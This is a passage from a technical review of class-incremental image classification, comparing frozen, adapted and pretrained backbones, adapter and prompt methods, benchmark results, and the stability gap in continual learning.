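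Training a pretrained network once, on the first classes, can also help it with later classes because their images often share a style. For example, a network pretrained on photographs can learn features of drawings from the first 20 classes of ImageNet-R that also apply to the later ones.

### Adding small modules at every step

Other methods keep adapting the model but change only a small number of added weights. *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes most of them as existing parameter-efficient fine-tuning techniques plus either a rule that selects modules for each image or a penalty that limits change.

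L2P feeds learned vectors, called prompts, into a transformer together with the image patches. Each prompt in its pool has a learned key. L2P first computes the image's features with the frozen network, then runs the network again with the prompts whose keys are most similar to those features. If it selects the wrong prompts, the resulting features may suit a different group of classes. DualPrompt adds a prompt shared by all steps, and CODA-Prompt replaces the hard selection with a weighted combination of prompts.

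TUNA, the method of Wang, Zhou and Ye, trains a new set of adapters at each step:

1. It trains the new adapters on the new classes, with a penalty that pushes them away from the directions that earlier adapters use.
2. It stores the mean and variance of each new class's features, and uses them in later steps to create artificial features that protect the head.
3. It merges all adapters so far into one universal adapter. For each weight, it takes the sign of the sum across adapters and the largest value with that sign. Weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 sum to 0.6, so the merged weight is 0.5.
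4. For a test image, it computes a prediction with every adapter, chooses the most confident one, and adds its scores to those of the universal adapter.

The universal adapter is meant to distinguish similar classes learned in different steps. In one example from the paper, an adapter specialised in one step's classes labelled a golden retriever as a lion, and the universal adapter corrected the error. The drawback is that after ten steps, each image has to pass through the network eleven times.

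*CL-LoRA* (He, Duan and Zhu, 2025) reduces this overhead by sharing some of its modules. Each module is a low-rank update, which adds a product $AB$ of two thin matrices to a pretrained weight matrix. With rank 10, $A$ and $B$ together have about 15,000 entries, compared with 590,000 in the full matrix.

The first six blocks share one set of updates across all steps. $B$ is random and fixed in these updates, and the method trains only $A$. Distillation at the sixth block limits how far the shared features move, most strongly in the dimensions that earlier training changed most. The last six blocks get a new set of updates at each step. At test time, the method runs the first six blocks once and the last six once with each step's updates, then picks the class with the most similar prototype. After 20 steps, this takes 126 passes through adapted blocks instead of 240.

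He and colleagues varied how many blocks share their updates. Accuracy was highest when some blocks shared updates and others did not, and it was clearly worse when all 12 did. They also compared methods on ImageNet-R in 40 steps of 5 classes, averaged over ten runs. CL-LoRA ended at 74.5 percent, compared with 71.4 for EASE (which adds adapters at every step), 71.1 for RanPAC and 60.6 for L2P. On CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, RanPAC reached 87.6 percent and CL-LoRA 85.3.

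### Fine-tuning the whole network slowly

SLCA updates every weight, which makes it the closest of these methods to end-to-end training. At each step, it trains the backbone with a lower learning rate than the head, so that the pretrained features change only gradually. It then retrains the head on artificial features, as EFC++ does, but it doesn't correct the stored means and covariances for drift, so it relies on the drift being small.

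That becomes less safe as the number of steps grows. *Mixture of Noise for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares SLCA with ACIL, both starting from the same pretrained ViT-B/16. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | CIFAR-100, 50 steps | CUB-200, 10 steps | CUB-200, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCA, whole network updated | 89.3 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
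| ACIL, backbone frozen | 86.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

With ten steps on CIFAR-100, the features learned by slow fine-tuning added 2.6 points. On the bird species of CUB-200, slow fine-tuning was worse from the start, and its performance fell much further with more steps, probably because similar species lie close together in feature space and even a small drift can mix them up.

### Results on shared benchmarks

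Wang, Zhou and Ye ran all four kinds of method from the same ImageNet-21K weights, without exemplars. They tested on ImageNet-R in ten steps of 20 classes, CIFAR-100 in twenty steps of 5, and ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Method | What it trains | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
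| SimpleCIL | Nothing | 54.6 | 81.3 | 53.6 |
| APER | Adapters, first step only | 68.0 | 85.2 | 55.2 |
| RanPAC | Backbone adapted on the first step only | 77.9 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| L2P | Prompts, every step | 69.8 | 79.9 | 52.2 |
| CODA-Prompt | Prompts, every step | 72.3 | 82.0 | 53.3 |
| EASE | New adapters, every step | 76.2 | 85.8 | 57.9 |
| TUNA | New adapters, every step | 79.4 | 90.7 | 66.3 |
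| SLCA | Whole network, every step | 77.0 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

Methods that train more don't consistently score higher. RanPAC stops adapting after the first step but beats SLCA and both prompt methods on all three datasets. APER also stops adapting then but scores almost 10 points lower than RanPAC on ImageNet-R, so the head probably matters about as much as the adaptation.

The table comes from a single class order, and small gaps in it mean little. In a second comparison with the same weights and the same split of ImageNet-R, Wang, Zhou and Ye list TUNA at 80.95 percent instead of 79.42, a difference as large as TUNA's lead over RanPAC.

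### Frozen, adapted once or adapted at every step

Measuring how much continued adaptation adds requires comparing methods with the same head and starting weights. Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *One Adapter, One Pass*, using a ridge-regression head and ten class orders. The last column of the table comes from the federated study by Dopico-Castro and colleagues, where the data stay with separate clients. All numbers are final accuracies in percent.

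| Adaptation | ImageNet-R, 10 steps | CIFAR-100, 20 steps | VTAB, 5 steps | ImageNet-R, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 86.2 | 92.8 | 66.0 |
| First step only | 79.3 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 72.0 |
| Every step | 80.4 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 72.2 |

Adapting the network at every step added 15.1 points on ImageNet-R, and adapting it only at the first step added 14.0. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 4.8 and 4.0 points. On VTAB, they were 1.4 and only 0.9. VTAB combines five visually distinct domains, one per step, so adapting to the first helps less with the others. These results fit the idea that the network mostly learns the style of the images in the first step.

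The remaining gain from every-step adaptation is small but consistent, and it depends on keeping the head up to date. Dopico-Castro and colleagues penalise feature drift during training and then use a simplified version of DPCR's linear map $P$ to update the head's running sums, which go out of date as the adapter changes:

$$M \leftarrow P^\top M P, \qquad t_k \leftarrow P^\top t_k$$

To see what happens without these corrections, they retrained the head on all the data after the last step. With the retrained head, the features from adapting at every step gave accuracy more than 2 points higher on ImageNet-R than those from adapting only at the first step. Without retraining, the outdated sums lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, so adapting at every step ended up barely more accurate despite its better features.

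Neither the linear map nor the drift penalty was enough alone. On the 20 steps of CIFAR-100, the linear map alone left the head 2.3 points worse than no correction, because the features had moved too far for it to describe. Using both eliminated the loss from outdated sums.

This also casts some doubt on the near tie in the federated study. Adapting at every step beat adapting only at the first step by 1.8 points in average incremental accuracy but by only 0.2 in final accuracy, as one would expect if the stored statistics became less accurate over time. There is still a strong practical argument for stopping early, since adapting at every step used 2,400 watt-hours and adapting only at the first used 588.

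The single adapter also outperformed EASE and TUNA, whose separate adapters are meant to protect old knowledge because later steps can't overwrite them. Dopico-Castro and colleagues tested this on VTAB by mixing several domains into each step while keeping the total number of steps and classes the same. EASE lost up to 8.6 points and the single adapter only 0.6. Even a method with one adapter per domain, which always received the correct domain label, lost 13.4 points. Each domain now appeared in several steps, so its adapter kept changing and its stored statistics went out of date. Separate adapters help when the steps are clearly distinct, but a random class order rarely produces such steps.

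### Initial training against the choice of algorithm

The experiments so far use only a few datasets and mostly the same starting weights. *An Analysis of Initial Training Strategies for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Petit, Soumm and colleagues, 2023) varies both. It combines 13 ways of training the initial network, 3 algorithms, 16 datasets and 2 ways of splitting the classes, in 1,248 experiments. The datasets include plants, food, faces, traffic signs, paintings and aircraft. Of the three algorithms, SLDA and FeTrIL freeze the backbone, while BSIL fine-tunes the network at every step.

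This table shows average incremental accuracy, in percent, for five of the 13 strategies over all datasets and both splits. "First classes" means the classes in the dataset's own first step. DINOv2 is a network trained on about 150 million unlabeled images.

| Initial training | BSIL | SLDA | FeTrIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first classes only | 44.9 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 39.9 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
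| ResNet-50, ImageNet, then first classes | 62.9 | 65.3 | 68.4 |
| Transformer, DINOv2 | 70.4 | 75.7 | 72.4 |
| Transformer, DINOv2, then first classes | 24.0 | 45.9 | 39.2 |

The method of adaptation can matter as much as the decision to adapt, which may explain why the last row seems to contradict the case for first-step adaptation. Petit and colleagues changed the transformer's own last layers, while the adapter studies left the pretrained weights alone and added a few new ones.

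They then fitted a linear regression that predicts each experiment's result from its initial training, algorithm and dataset:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Train} + \beta_2\,\text{Algorithm} + \beta_3\,\text{Data} + \varepsilon$$

To measure the importance of a factor, they used partial $\eta^2$. It compares the variation that the factor explains with the variation that no factor explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

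$SS$ stands for a sum of squares. A value of 0 means that the factor explains nothing further.

| Predicted result | Initial training | Algorithm | Dataset | Initial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average incremental accuracy | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.24 | not included |
| Average incremental accuracy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Forgetting | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.03 | not included |

Initial training was the most important factor for average accuracy, and the algorithm was by far the most important for forgetting. When the regression also included accuracy after the first step, the algorithm mattered more than initial training for average accuracy too. But initial training works largely by raising accuracy after the first step, so the second row shows only the rest of its effect.

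These values also depend on which options Petit and colleagues included. Their 13 strategies range from very good to very poor, which makes initial training look important. BSIL scored 16 points below the other two algorithms on average, which accounts for most of the influence of algorithm choice in the second row. A comparison of three strong algorithms would probably give a lower value.

Networks with higher initial accuracy also forgot more, since they had more accuracy to lose. The coefficient was 0.16, so each extra point of initial accuracy predicts 0.16 points more forgetting, although the paper gives this as 16 points.

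The advantage of outside data depended on the number of classes in the first step. Most pretrained strategies clearly beat training on the first classes alone when there were 10 of them, but no strategy was significantly better than any other when there were 100, though fewer experiments covered that case. This agrees with the earlier finding that a backbone trained on more classes leaves less room for improvement.

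### When the test classes appear in the pretraining data

Critics object that a pretrained network may have already seen the classes it is supposed to learn. All 200 classes of ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, so its drawings are new only in style to a network pretrained on ImageNet. Rakotoarivony (2025) writes in *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* that researchers commonly train incremental learners from random weights because of this potential overlap.

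*One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) suggests how much further exposure helps. It reports results on ImageNet-R, in steps of 10 classes, for two versions of ViT-B/16. Both were trained on ImageNet-21K, and one was then trained further on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, which include all 200 test classes. The extra training raised the final accuracy of SD-LoRA, a low-rank method, from 70.8 to 74.6 percent. TUNA gained only 0.9 points, and two stronger methods gained 0.5.

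This comparison can't show the full effect of overlap, because both versions were trained on ImageNet-21K, which already contains nearly all of those 1,000 classes. The extra training that one version received on these classes could also have improved its features in general.

*Future-Proofing Class Incremental Learning* (2024) offers more direct evidence that the choice of classes used to train the backbone matters. It used an image generator to create pictures of classes that would arrive in later steps, and trained the backbone on them in advance. On CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, this worked better than training on real photographs of other classes. The method requires knowing the names of the future classes.

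Petit and colleagues tried to avoid overlap between the pretraining and test data by choosing several datasets whose classes aren't among ImageNet's standard 1,000. This works for the networks pretrained on those 1,000 classes, but probably not for DINOv2, because they drew some of the test classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images make up a large part of DINOv2's training set. DINOv2 gave the best result in 19 of the 32 combinations of dataset and split.

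### Domains far from the pretraining data

If pretraining helps because its data covers the target domain, it should help less when the data doesn't cover that domain. Feillet, Popescu and Hudelot (2025) tested this in *A Reality Check on Pre-training for Exemplar-free Class-Incremental Learning*, using four datasets of 1,000 classes each, which show faces, plants, a range of living species, and landmarks. They combined each frozen pretrained network with four simple heads. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on the first step's classes. In some of these runs, they added 1,000 classes from the same domain, using either real images from ImageNet-21K or synthetic ones.

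The pretrained networks did poorly on faces, because none of their training sets covered faces specifically. Petit and colleagues had also found that training on the first classes alone was better for a 1,000-class set of faces. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K or DINOv2's data did well on living species, since both datasets contain many plants and animals.

The landmark result is more surprising, because DINOv2's training set includes an extended version of the dataset the test classes came from. Feillet and colleagues still got better results from networks trained on the first step plus additional landmark classes, with about a thousandth as many images as DINOv2 used. Overlap with the test data therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage, and a small training set devoted to one domain can produce more useful features than a huge one in which that domain is a minor part. The two kinds of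 network also differ in architecture, which may explain some of the gap.

Fine-grained classes, which differ only in small details, are another possible weakness. Rakotoarivony tested a method that learns new classes without labels, grouping the new images by their features and treating each group as a class. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered final accuracy from 40.6 to 38.3 percent on car models, from 46.5 to 41.8 on aircraft and from 53.4 to 49.6 on cat and dog breeds. He suggests that pretraining made the features too general to separate such similar classes.

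This is weak evidence against pretraining in ordinary class-incremental learning. Rakotoarivony didn't run a version with both pretraining and correct labels, so the loss could come from worse groups. He also kept training the whole network at the same high initial learning rate he used for random weights, which may have erased much of what the network learned in pretraining.

Results with frozen CLIP features are more mixed. In the TAP experiments, SimpleCIL reached 87.4 percent on car models but only 47.9 percent on aircraft. TAP's head raised the aircraft result to 64.6 percent, so the features contained finer distinctions than SimpleCIL's class means captured.

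### The argument from practice

Defenders of pretraining reply that anyone building an image classifier today can download a pretrained network, so a benchmark that forbids one tests a situation few users face. They see overlap between the pretraining data and the new classes as an advantage, because users want the classifier to recognise those classes and don't mind where its features came from.

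Advocates of pretraining can also point out that training from scratch fails on harder datasets. *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* reports large performance drops for methods trained from scratch on datasets like CUB-200. In the online learning tests in *LibContinual* (2025) on ImageNet-R, LwF and EWC trained from scratch ended at 2.4 and 1.5 percent, while DualPrompt, which uses a pretrained network, reached 62.8 percent.

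The argument for starting from a pretrained model is a good one for deciding which system to build, but it is much weaker for deciding which algorithm prevents forgetting, because such an algorithm adds little when the network already separates the classes. The argument also assumes that a suitable pretrained network exists. Dopico-Castro and colleagues name medical imaging and satellite data as fields where pretrained features may be missing or transfer poorly. In those fields, one check that takes little compute is to compare a frozen pretrained network with one trained on the first step's classes, using the same head for both.

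## Whether any method removes the early drop

No method removes the early drop completely, because accuracy would fall when new classes arrive even if the network forgot nothing. Continuing to train the backbone reduces the drop a lot when the first step is small, but makes little difference to overall accuracy when the first step holds half the classes.

### Four parts of the drop

The early drop has four parts:

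1. The network has more classes to choose from.
2. The head favours the newest classes, which is recency bias.
3. The features don't suit the new classes, or they no longer suit the old ones because the backbone has changed.
4. Old-class accuracy dips temporarily during training.

Three measurements are enough to separate the first three parts. Let $A_t$ be the network's accuracy after step $t$, $P_t$ its accuracy once its head has been retrained on all the data, and $J_t$ the accuracy of joint training. After the base step, all three are about equal, because the network has trained on every class there is. The drop at the first new step is then

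$$A_1 - A_2 \approx \underbrace{(J_1 - J_2)}_{\text{more classes}} + \underbrace{(P_2 - A_2)}_{\text{head}} + \underbrace{(J_2 - P_2)}_{\text{features}}$$

In Wu and colleagues' replay experiment, accuracy fell by 12.8 points when the second 20 classes were added. Retraining the head recovered 3.9 points. The other 8.9 came from having to choose among 40 classes instead of 20 and from the features. Separating those two effects would require the accuracy of a model trained jointly on the same 40 classes. Under plain fine-tuning, the head would account for a much larger share of the drop.

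Accuracy curves usually don't show the temporary dip, because researchers measure accuracy after each step's training ends. The dip matters if people use the network while it trains, or if training stops before old-class accuracy has recovered.

The table shows what each position does about the last three parts, since none can remove the first.

| Position | Recency bias | Unsuitable features | Temporary dip |
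|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the backbone | Avoided by a head built from running sums | Remain, unless the first step is broad | None with such a head |
| Train with exemplars | Reduced, especially with a correction such as BiC | Reduced most by adding backbones, as DER does | Remains |
| Train without exemplars | Reduced by retraining the head on artificial features | Reduced, at the cost of feature drift | Possible while the backbone trains |
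| Start from a pretrained model | Depends on the head | Largely solved if pretraining covers the domain | None if the backbone is frozen and the head uses running sums |

### Freezing against training from warm and cold starts

Magistri and colleagues compared EFC++, which keeps training its backbone, with FeCAM, which freezes it after the first step. Both used a ResNet-18 that started from random weights. In the warm start, the network learned half the classes first and the rest in ten steps. In the cold starts, it learned all the classes in ten or twenty equal steps. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds with different class orders.

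| Dataset | Warm: FeCAM | Warm: EFC++ | Cold, 10 steps: FeCAM | Cold, 10 steps: EFC++ | Cold, 20 steps: FeCAM | Cold, 20 steps: EFC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 23.8 | 33.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.8 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 25.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 67.7 | 69.3 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 26.0 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 58.7 | 59.1 | 36.2 | 44.7 | 27.2 | 37.5 |

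Whether freezing can compete depends largely on the size of the first step. EFC++ led by at most 1.6 points from the warm start, but by 6.7 to 18.4 from the cold start with ten steps. When Magistri and colleagues followed a large first step with twenty small ones, FeCAM was slightly ahead on three of the datasets and level on ImageNet-Subset.

A method that keeps training its backbone also does worse when the first step is small. EFC++ lost 14 to 15 points on every dataset when ten equal steps replaced the warm start, while FeCAM lost 20 to 32.

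The share of classes in the first step seems to matter more than their number. In the cold start on ImageNet-1K, the backbone trained on 100 classes and about 130,000 images before FeCAM froze it. That is five times as many images as in the warm start on CIFAR-100, where freezing was as good as training. Yet FeCAM finished 8.6 points behind on ImageNet-1K, because 900 classes arrived after the backbone was frozen.

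Other methods also change rank. This table compares final accuracy in percent, with ten new steps after the warm start and ten equal steps from the cold start.

| Method | What it does with the backbone | CIFAR-100 warm | CIFAR-100 cold | ImageNet-Subset warm | ImageNet-Subset cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Protects important weights | 21.1 | 31.2 | 16.2 | 24.6 |
| LwF | Preserves outputs on new images | 20.7 | 32.8 | 21.9 | 37.7 |
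| PASS | Limits all feature drift | 53.4 | 30.5 | 52.0 | 26.4 |
| SSRE | Limits all feature drift | 57.5 | 30.4 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| FeTrIL | Freezes it | 56.8 | 34.9 | 63.6 | 36.2 |
| FeCAM | Freezes it | 62.1 | 37.6 | 67.7 | 35.5 |
| R-DFCIL | Distils with synthetic images of old classes | 52.2 | 42.1 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| EFC++ | Limits drift in important directions | 62.2 | 47.5 | 69.3 | 53.9 |

On CIFAR-100, PASS and SSRE beat LwF by more than 30 points from the warm start but were slightly behind it from the cold start. LwF does little to stop forgetting, yet it beat FeCAM from the cold start on ImageNet-Subset. LwF and EWC also scored higher from the cold start than from the warm one. A likely reason is that they mostly recognise the newest classes, and each step from the cold start added ten classes instead of five.

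### When the advantage appears

A method could lead in final accuracy because its early drop is smaller or because its later decline is slower. Magistri and colleagues plot accuracy after each step without listing the numbers, but the averages they report are enough to estimate when EFC++ pulled ahead.

On CIFAR-100 with ten equal steps, average incremental accuracy was 61.6 percent for EFC++ and 52.5 percent for FeCAM. Both methods have the same accuracy after the first step. Over the nine later steps, EFC++ led by about 10.0 points on average, and its final lead was 9.9. A lead that grew steadily from zero to 9.9 would have averaged only about 5.5 points, so EFC++ gained most of its advantage in the first few steps. This means that training the backbone reduced the early drop.

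On ImageNet-Subset, the same calculation gives an average lead of 15.6 points and a final lead of 18.4. Much of the lead again appeared early, but it also kept growing.

FeCAM, which keeps its network frozen, has a stronger bias toward base classes than EFC++. After the last step from the cold start on CIFAR-100, FeCAM was more accurate than EFC++ only on the classes from the first step. From the warm start, FeCAM was again better on the base classes and EFC++ was better on the later ones, although their overall scores were nearly identical at 62.1 and 62.2 percent.

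Magistri and colleagues ran a test with six image styles, such as clip art, paintings and sketches, adding 100 classes in a new style at each step. FeCAM ended at 36.4 percent and EFC++ at 39.3. Freezing the backbone again did better on the first style, and training it did better on most of the later ones. Paintings were an exception, possibly because they resemble the clip art that the backbone learned first.

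### Other differences between the sequences

The warm and cold sequences also differ in the size of their later steps, but that alone can't explain why freezing does so badly from a cold start. On CIFAR-100, the warm start adds 5 classes at a time, and the cold start with ten steps adds 10. The cold start with twenty steps adds 5, the same as the warm start, and FeCAM still finished 9.9 points behind EFC++. The step sizes match in the same way on the other three datasets, and FeCAM was well behind on all of them.

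In another experiment that controlled for step size, Magistri and colleagues trained EFC++ from random weights on the same small steps, in the same class order, as the second half of a warm-start sequence. Without the large first step, the true class means moved further from the stored prototypes, and the prototype updates corrected less of that movement. This helps explain why EFC++ also loses accuracy from a cold start.

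The two methods have different heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone. Magistri and colleagues also compared EFC++ with DS-AL, which freezes its backbone but has a different head from FeCAM. Their results make it less likely that FeCAM's head explains the gap. With ten equal steps on CIFAR-100, DS-AL reached 36.8 percent accuracy and EFC++ reached 49.5 percent in the same code. On ImageNet-100, they reached 45.6 and 55.9 percent.

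Training the backbone doesn't guarantee an advantage, though. With twenty steps on ImageNet-100, DS-AL scored 34.1 percent, while ADC, which keeps training its backbone, scored 32.2.

A backbone that is never trained can also do surprisingly well. Jučas and Pan report that CIRCLE, their method with fixed random features, is competitive with other cold-start methods at 10 to 20 steps. Random features have no bias towards the first classes, unlike features trained on a small first step and then frozen. So freezing from a cold start may hurt more because the features were fitted to too few classes than because they stop changing.

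EFC++ also no longer has the best cold-start results. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) presents APR, which uses adversarial changes to images to make up for missing old examples. With ten steps, its final accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier method in the comparison by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100, 4.5 on Tiny ImageNet and 5.2 on ImageNet-Subset. It also beat FeCAM from a warm start on CIFAR-100. But training on ImageNet-Subset took 31.0 hours, compared with 2.9 for FeCAM. Users with little computing power might reasonably choose FeCAM, the frozen method, after a large first step.

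### How far both remain from joint training

From the warm start, both FeCAM and EFC++ were about 9 points below joint training's 71.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and 11 points below its 69.8 percent on ImageNet-1K. From the cold start with ten steps, FeCAM was 33 to 34 points below joint training and EFC++ was 23 to 25 points below. Training the backbone, as EFC++ does, therefore closed only 25 to 30 percent of the cold-start gap between FeCAM and joint training.

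Pretraining can close much more of it. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2025) compares joint training with RanPAC, which keeps its features largely fixed, and SLCA++, a version of the slow fine-tuning method SLCA. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | RanPAC | SLCA++ | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.1 | 91.5 | 93.6 |
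| CUB-200 (birds) | 85.8 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.6 | 78.1 | 82.7 |
| Cars-196 | 53.8 | 74.0 | 83.8 |

On CIFAR-100 and the bird species, little of the accuracy loss is left to remove. On car models, RanPAC was 30 points below joint training, and SLCA++ closed two thirds of that gap. Starting from a pretrained model therefore solves the feature problem only when the pretrained features already separate the new classes.

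### The stability gap

Sometimes a network's accuracy on old classes falls sharply just after training switches to new ones, then partly or fully recovers. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars named this the stability gap after measuring accuracy throughout training instead of only at the end of each step. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) compares a network trained with replay to a student who keeps taking French lessons while learning Spanish. The network usually ends up good at both the old and new classes, but it first gets worse at the old ones.

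Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, define the gap as the largest relative fall in accuracy on an old step's classes while the network trains on a new step:

$$SG = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - \min A_{\text{during}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

If accuracy on the old classes falls from 70 to 28 percent and then recovers to 63, the stability gap is 60 percent, although the lasting loss is only 7 points.

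The gap appears even when the network can replay all its old data. One reason may be the size of the cross-entropy gradient, which is $1 - p_y$ for the score of an image's own class, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. Just after the switch, this probability might be 0.95 for an old image and 0.01 for a new one, giving gradients of 0.05 and 0.99. Even if each batch contains equal numbers of old and new images, the gradients from the new ones are then about 20 times as large. The old images produce large gradients only after the probabilities of their correct classes have fallen.

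This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears when the new data comes from the same distribution as the old. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes an experiment by Kamath and colleagues with such data. A straight path of low loss connected the weights before and after training, but gradient descent with momentum left that path at every switch.

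Evidence from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, also points to the path that training takes. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. All three tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each rotated the four numbers describing the cart and pole differently. The agents kept practising every earlier task in equal proportion and were told which task they were in.

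With all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partially or completely. The researchers ran each algorithm with 50 random seeds. The pattern persisted when they kept the optimiser's state and the stored experience across the switch, so resetting these wasn't the cause.

Pusch and colleagues then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the weights before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along this line, although it had fallen sharply during training, so there was a path that avoided the drop. For the other two, performance also fell along the line, so this path would not have avoided it. These experiments added no new classes or actions, so the stability gap doesn't require new outputs in the head.

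### How much of it comes from the head

In image classification, the head seems to make the losses much worse. Łapacz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 2,000 exemplars and classified the same features with the trained linear head, with class means computed from the exemplars, and with class means computed from all the old data. A real learner couldn't use the third method, but it shows how well the features still separate the classes. The table gives percentages.

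| Dataset and steps | Gap: linear head | Gap: exemplar means | Gap: full-data means | Final accuracy: linear head | Final accuracy: exemplar means | Final accuracy: full-data means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 | 54.0 | 23.9 | 13.9 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 63.0 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 | 61.6 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 40.5 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 | 49.2 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 32.4 | 45.0 | 51.2 |

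Łapacz and colleagues conclude that the linear head is the main cause of the stability gap, but they acknowledge that their measure also counts losses that never recover. Their other results allow an estimate of how much accuracy did recover. On CIFAR-100 in five steps, old-class accuracy ended at about 15 percent with the linear head and about 38 percent with full-data means. In both cases, this was only 3 points above the average of its lowest values.

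Across all four rows, old classes recovered by at most 3 to 14 points with the linear head and 3 to 11 with full-data means. Changing the head therefore reduced lasting losses much more than temporary ones. Most of the improvement was a reduction in recency bias. After the last of five steps on CIFAR-100, the linear head labeled 69 to 80 percent of images from earlier steps as classes from the newest step, compared with 26 to 33 percent for exemplar means and 14 to 17 percent for joint training.

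How fast the backbone changes also matters. In a test on aircraft models, Łapacz and colleagues started from a pretrained network. With the linear head, using a lower learning rate for the backbone than for the head cut the gap from 62 to 27 percent. Classifying by exemplar means instead, at the normal learning rate, cut it to 23 percent, and doing both cut it to 10. Final accuracy rose from 44.6 percent with neither change to 56.5 percent with both.

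### Attempts to prevent the dip

One idea is to give the new classes better starting weights. Researchers usually initialise these weights at random, so the loss on new images is very high at first. Harun and Kanan (2025), in *A Good Start Matters*, instead compute them from the features of the training images by least squares:

$$W_{\text{LS}} = \frac{1}{C}\, M^\top \big(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

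Here $C$ is the number of classes, the columns of $M$ are the class means, $\mu$ is the mean of all features, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. This is a form of the ridge-regression head described earlier, but here it only initializes ordinary training.

The test used a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which then learned 365 types of places in five steps. The table shows accuracy in percent at the first switch to new classes, before any training on them.

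| Starting weights | New classes | ImageNet classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Class means | 21.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| Least squares | 48.4 | 75.8 | 72.3 |

Least squares helps new classes without doing much for old ones. During training with replay and a frozen backbone, it raised average accuracy on new classes from 49.7 to 57.3 percent, and the network learned them about five times as fast. Average accuracy on old classes stayed at 65.9 percent. When the top layers of the backbone could also change, new-class accuracy rose from 51.7 to 59.6 percent, and old-class accuracy went from 68.4 to 68.1.

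Łapacz and colleagues prepared the head in another way and got a similar result. They froze the backbone at the start of each step, trained only the new part of the head for a few passes through the data, and then trained everything together. This didn't make accuracy on the old classes any more stable. Untrained weights for new classes therefore probably aren't the main reason old-class accuracy falls, at least when the learner replays old images.

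Loss smoothing changes the training objective gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start with the old loss and move to the new one over $\tau$ updates:

$$L_k = (1-\alpha_k)\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha_k\,L_{\text{new}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \min(k/\tau, 1)$$

The large gradients from new images therefore have very little effect at first. For replay, the same idea applies to the weight of each image. If replayed images have a weight of 0.2, the weight of new images gradually rises from 0 to 0.8, while that of images from the step that has just ended falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Ordinary replay makes both changes immediately.

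Patil and colleagues found that loss smoothing substantially reduced the temporary drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, learned in five steps of two classes, though they plot this result without giving numbers. They also adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to new image styles. Gradually removing the ImageNet loss gave better accuracy on the new styles than keeping it at a fixed weight for the same length of time and then removing it all at once. This supports the idea that the abruptness of the change matters as well as the amount of old data.

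Loss smoothing needs old images, or at least stored targets that can stand in for the old loss. It also takes extra computation at the start of each step, and smoothing for too long slows adaptation.

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues change the optimiser. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights $w$ by a gain $g$, which rises when the network becomes uncertain and then returns to normal. The network computes with $gw$, and if $g$ stays constant during an update, $gw$ changes $g^2$ times as much as usual, or 2.25 times as much for a gain of 1.5. The researchers argue that the gain also makes the loss less sensitive to these larger updates. In joint training on several image benchmarks, their method had smaller stability gaps than three standard optimisers.

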